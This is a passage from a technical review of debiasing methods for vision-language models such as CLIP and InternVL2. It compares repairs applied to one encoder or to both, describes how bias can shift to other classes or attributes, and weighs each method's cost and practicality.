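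Treating both modalities doesn't guarantee a more complete repair. Jung and colleagues tested SFID against racial bias with labelled data for images only. In ViT-B/32, the average gap between skin tones fell only from 13.5 to 13.3 percentage points, although the widest gap for any occupation narrowed from 44.6 to 32.7. They don't compare repairing one encoder with repairing both for the same bias, so we can't tell from their results whether the second repair was necessary. We also can't tell whether SFID is better than DSO, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

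Some methods use both modalities but change only one. In *CABIN*, Pang, Qiao and colleagues trained a small network to translate CLIP's text vectors into image vectors. The difference between the translations of "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse" gives a gender direction, which the method removes from image vectors. This addresses the mismatch between the encoders without needing photographs labelled by gender.

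### How single repairs fail

Repairing one component can leave a second source of the same association. When researchers neutralized gender on both the image and language sides of GLIP, its bias fell further than when they neutralized either side alone. However, a second repair does not always help. Retraining both sides of PaliGemma2 did not leave a smaller gap on photographs of two people than retraining the language side alone.

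Bias can also move to another class. Removing CLIP's gender heads helped female doctors but made the model worse at recognizing nurses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar problem with contrastive activation addition, an older steering method that adds a fixed direction to the activations. In Gemma-3-12B, it reduced the overall preference for stereotypical choices from 18.3% to 8.2% but raised the average gap per occupation from 26.5% to 30.9%. The model now contradicted the stereotype in some occupations, which lowered the overall figure without making individual choices fairer. If a hiring assistant prefers men as both doctors and nurses, for example, the two preferences cancel out in the overall score.

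Repairing bias in one attribute can affect bias in another. In An and colleagues' control experiment, turning off the age neurons at full strength left a race skew of 63.0, compared with 57.6 for random neurons. Turning off the age neurons reduced gender skew more than turning off the gender neurons did, perhaps because 40% of the age neurons respond more to one gender.

Other repairs leave information in place but make it harder for one component to use. A classifier could predict gender from CLIP's image vectors with 95.9% accuracy before DeBiasLens was applied, 95.2% after it was applied at the usual strength, and 92.7% at full strength. A language backbone that links women with nursing therefore still receives the gender information it needs to apply that link.

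A repair can also narrow the gap between how a model treats men and women by damaging the model. In one version of DeBiasLens, An and colleagues gave all of InternVL2's gender neurons negative values instead of setting them to zero. The model's perception score dropped from 1,647 to 524 and was the same at nearly every strength, which suggests that it was giving much the same answers whatever the picture showed. Such a model might treat men and women identically. In an image generator, the damage can instead look like extreme bias. Jung and colleagues found that another repair, DeAR, made the image generator SDXL produce people of almost only one gender, even when the prompt specified the other.

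### When a single repair makes sense

A single repair often takes far fewer resources than retraining a model. DeBiasLens took about 1.4 hours of GPU time, and DSO needs only 600 training pairs. Both leave the original weights unchanged, so a developer can reduce the strength of the repair or switch it off if it causes problems.

For image search, repairing the text encoder takes less work than repairing the image encoder. A search service can store millions of image vectors and compare each new query with them, so an image repair requires changing every stored vector, while a text repair changes only the query. Removing a direction from either the query vector or the image vector has nearly the same effect on their similarity, so the text repair may be enough if both encoders represent the attribute in a similar way.

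Repairing an image encoder makes more sense if many LMMs use it. DeBiasLens returns vectors of the original length, which still fit each model's connector, so one autoencoder can be reused for several models. Developers would still have to test every model, because each backbone may respond differently to the altered vectors.

A team that can change only the language model can still reduce biased answers with DSO, whether the association came from pictures or text. But it has to choose λ for its own model, because at full strength the drop in accuracy on clear pairs ranged from zero in Gemma-3-12B to 16.5 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.
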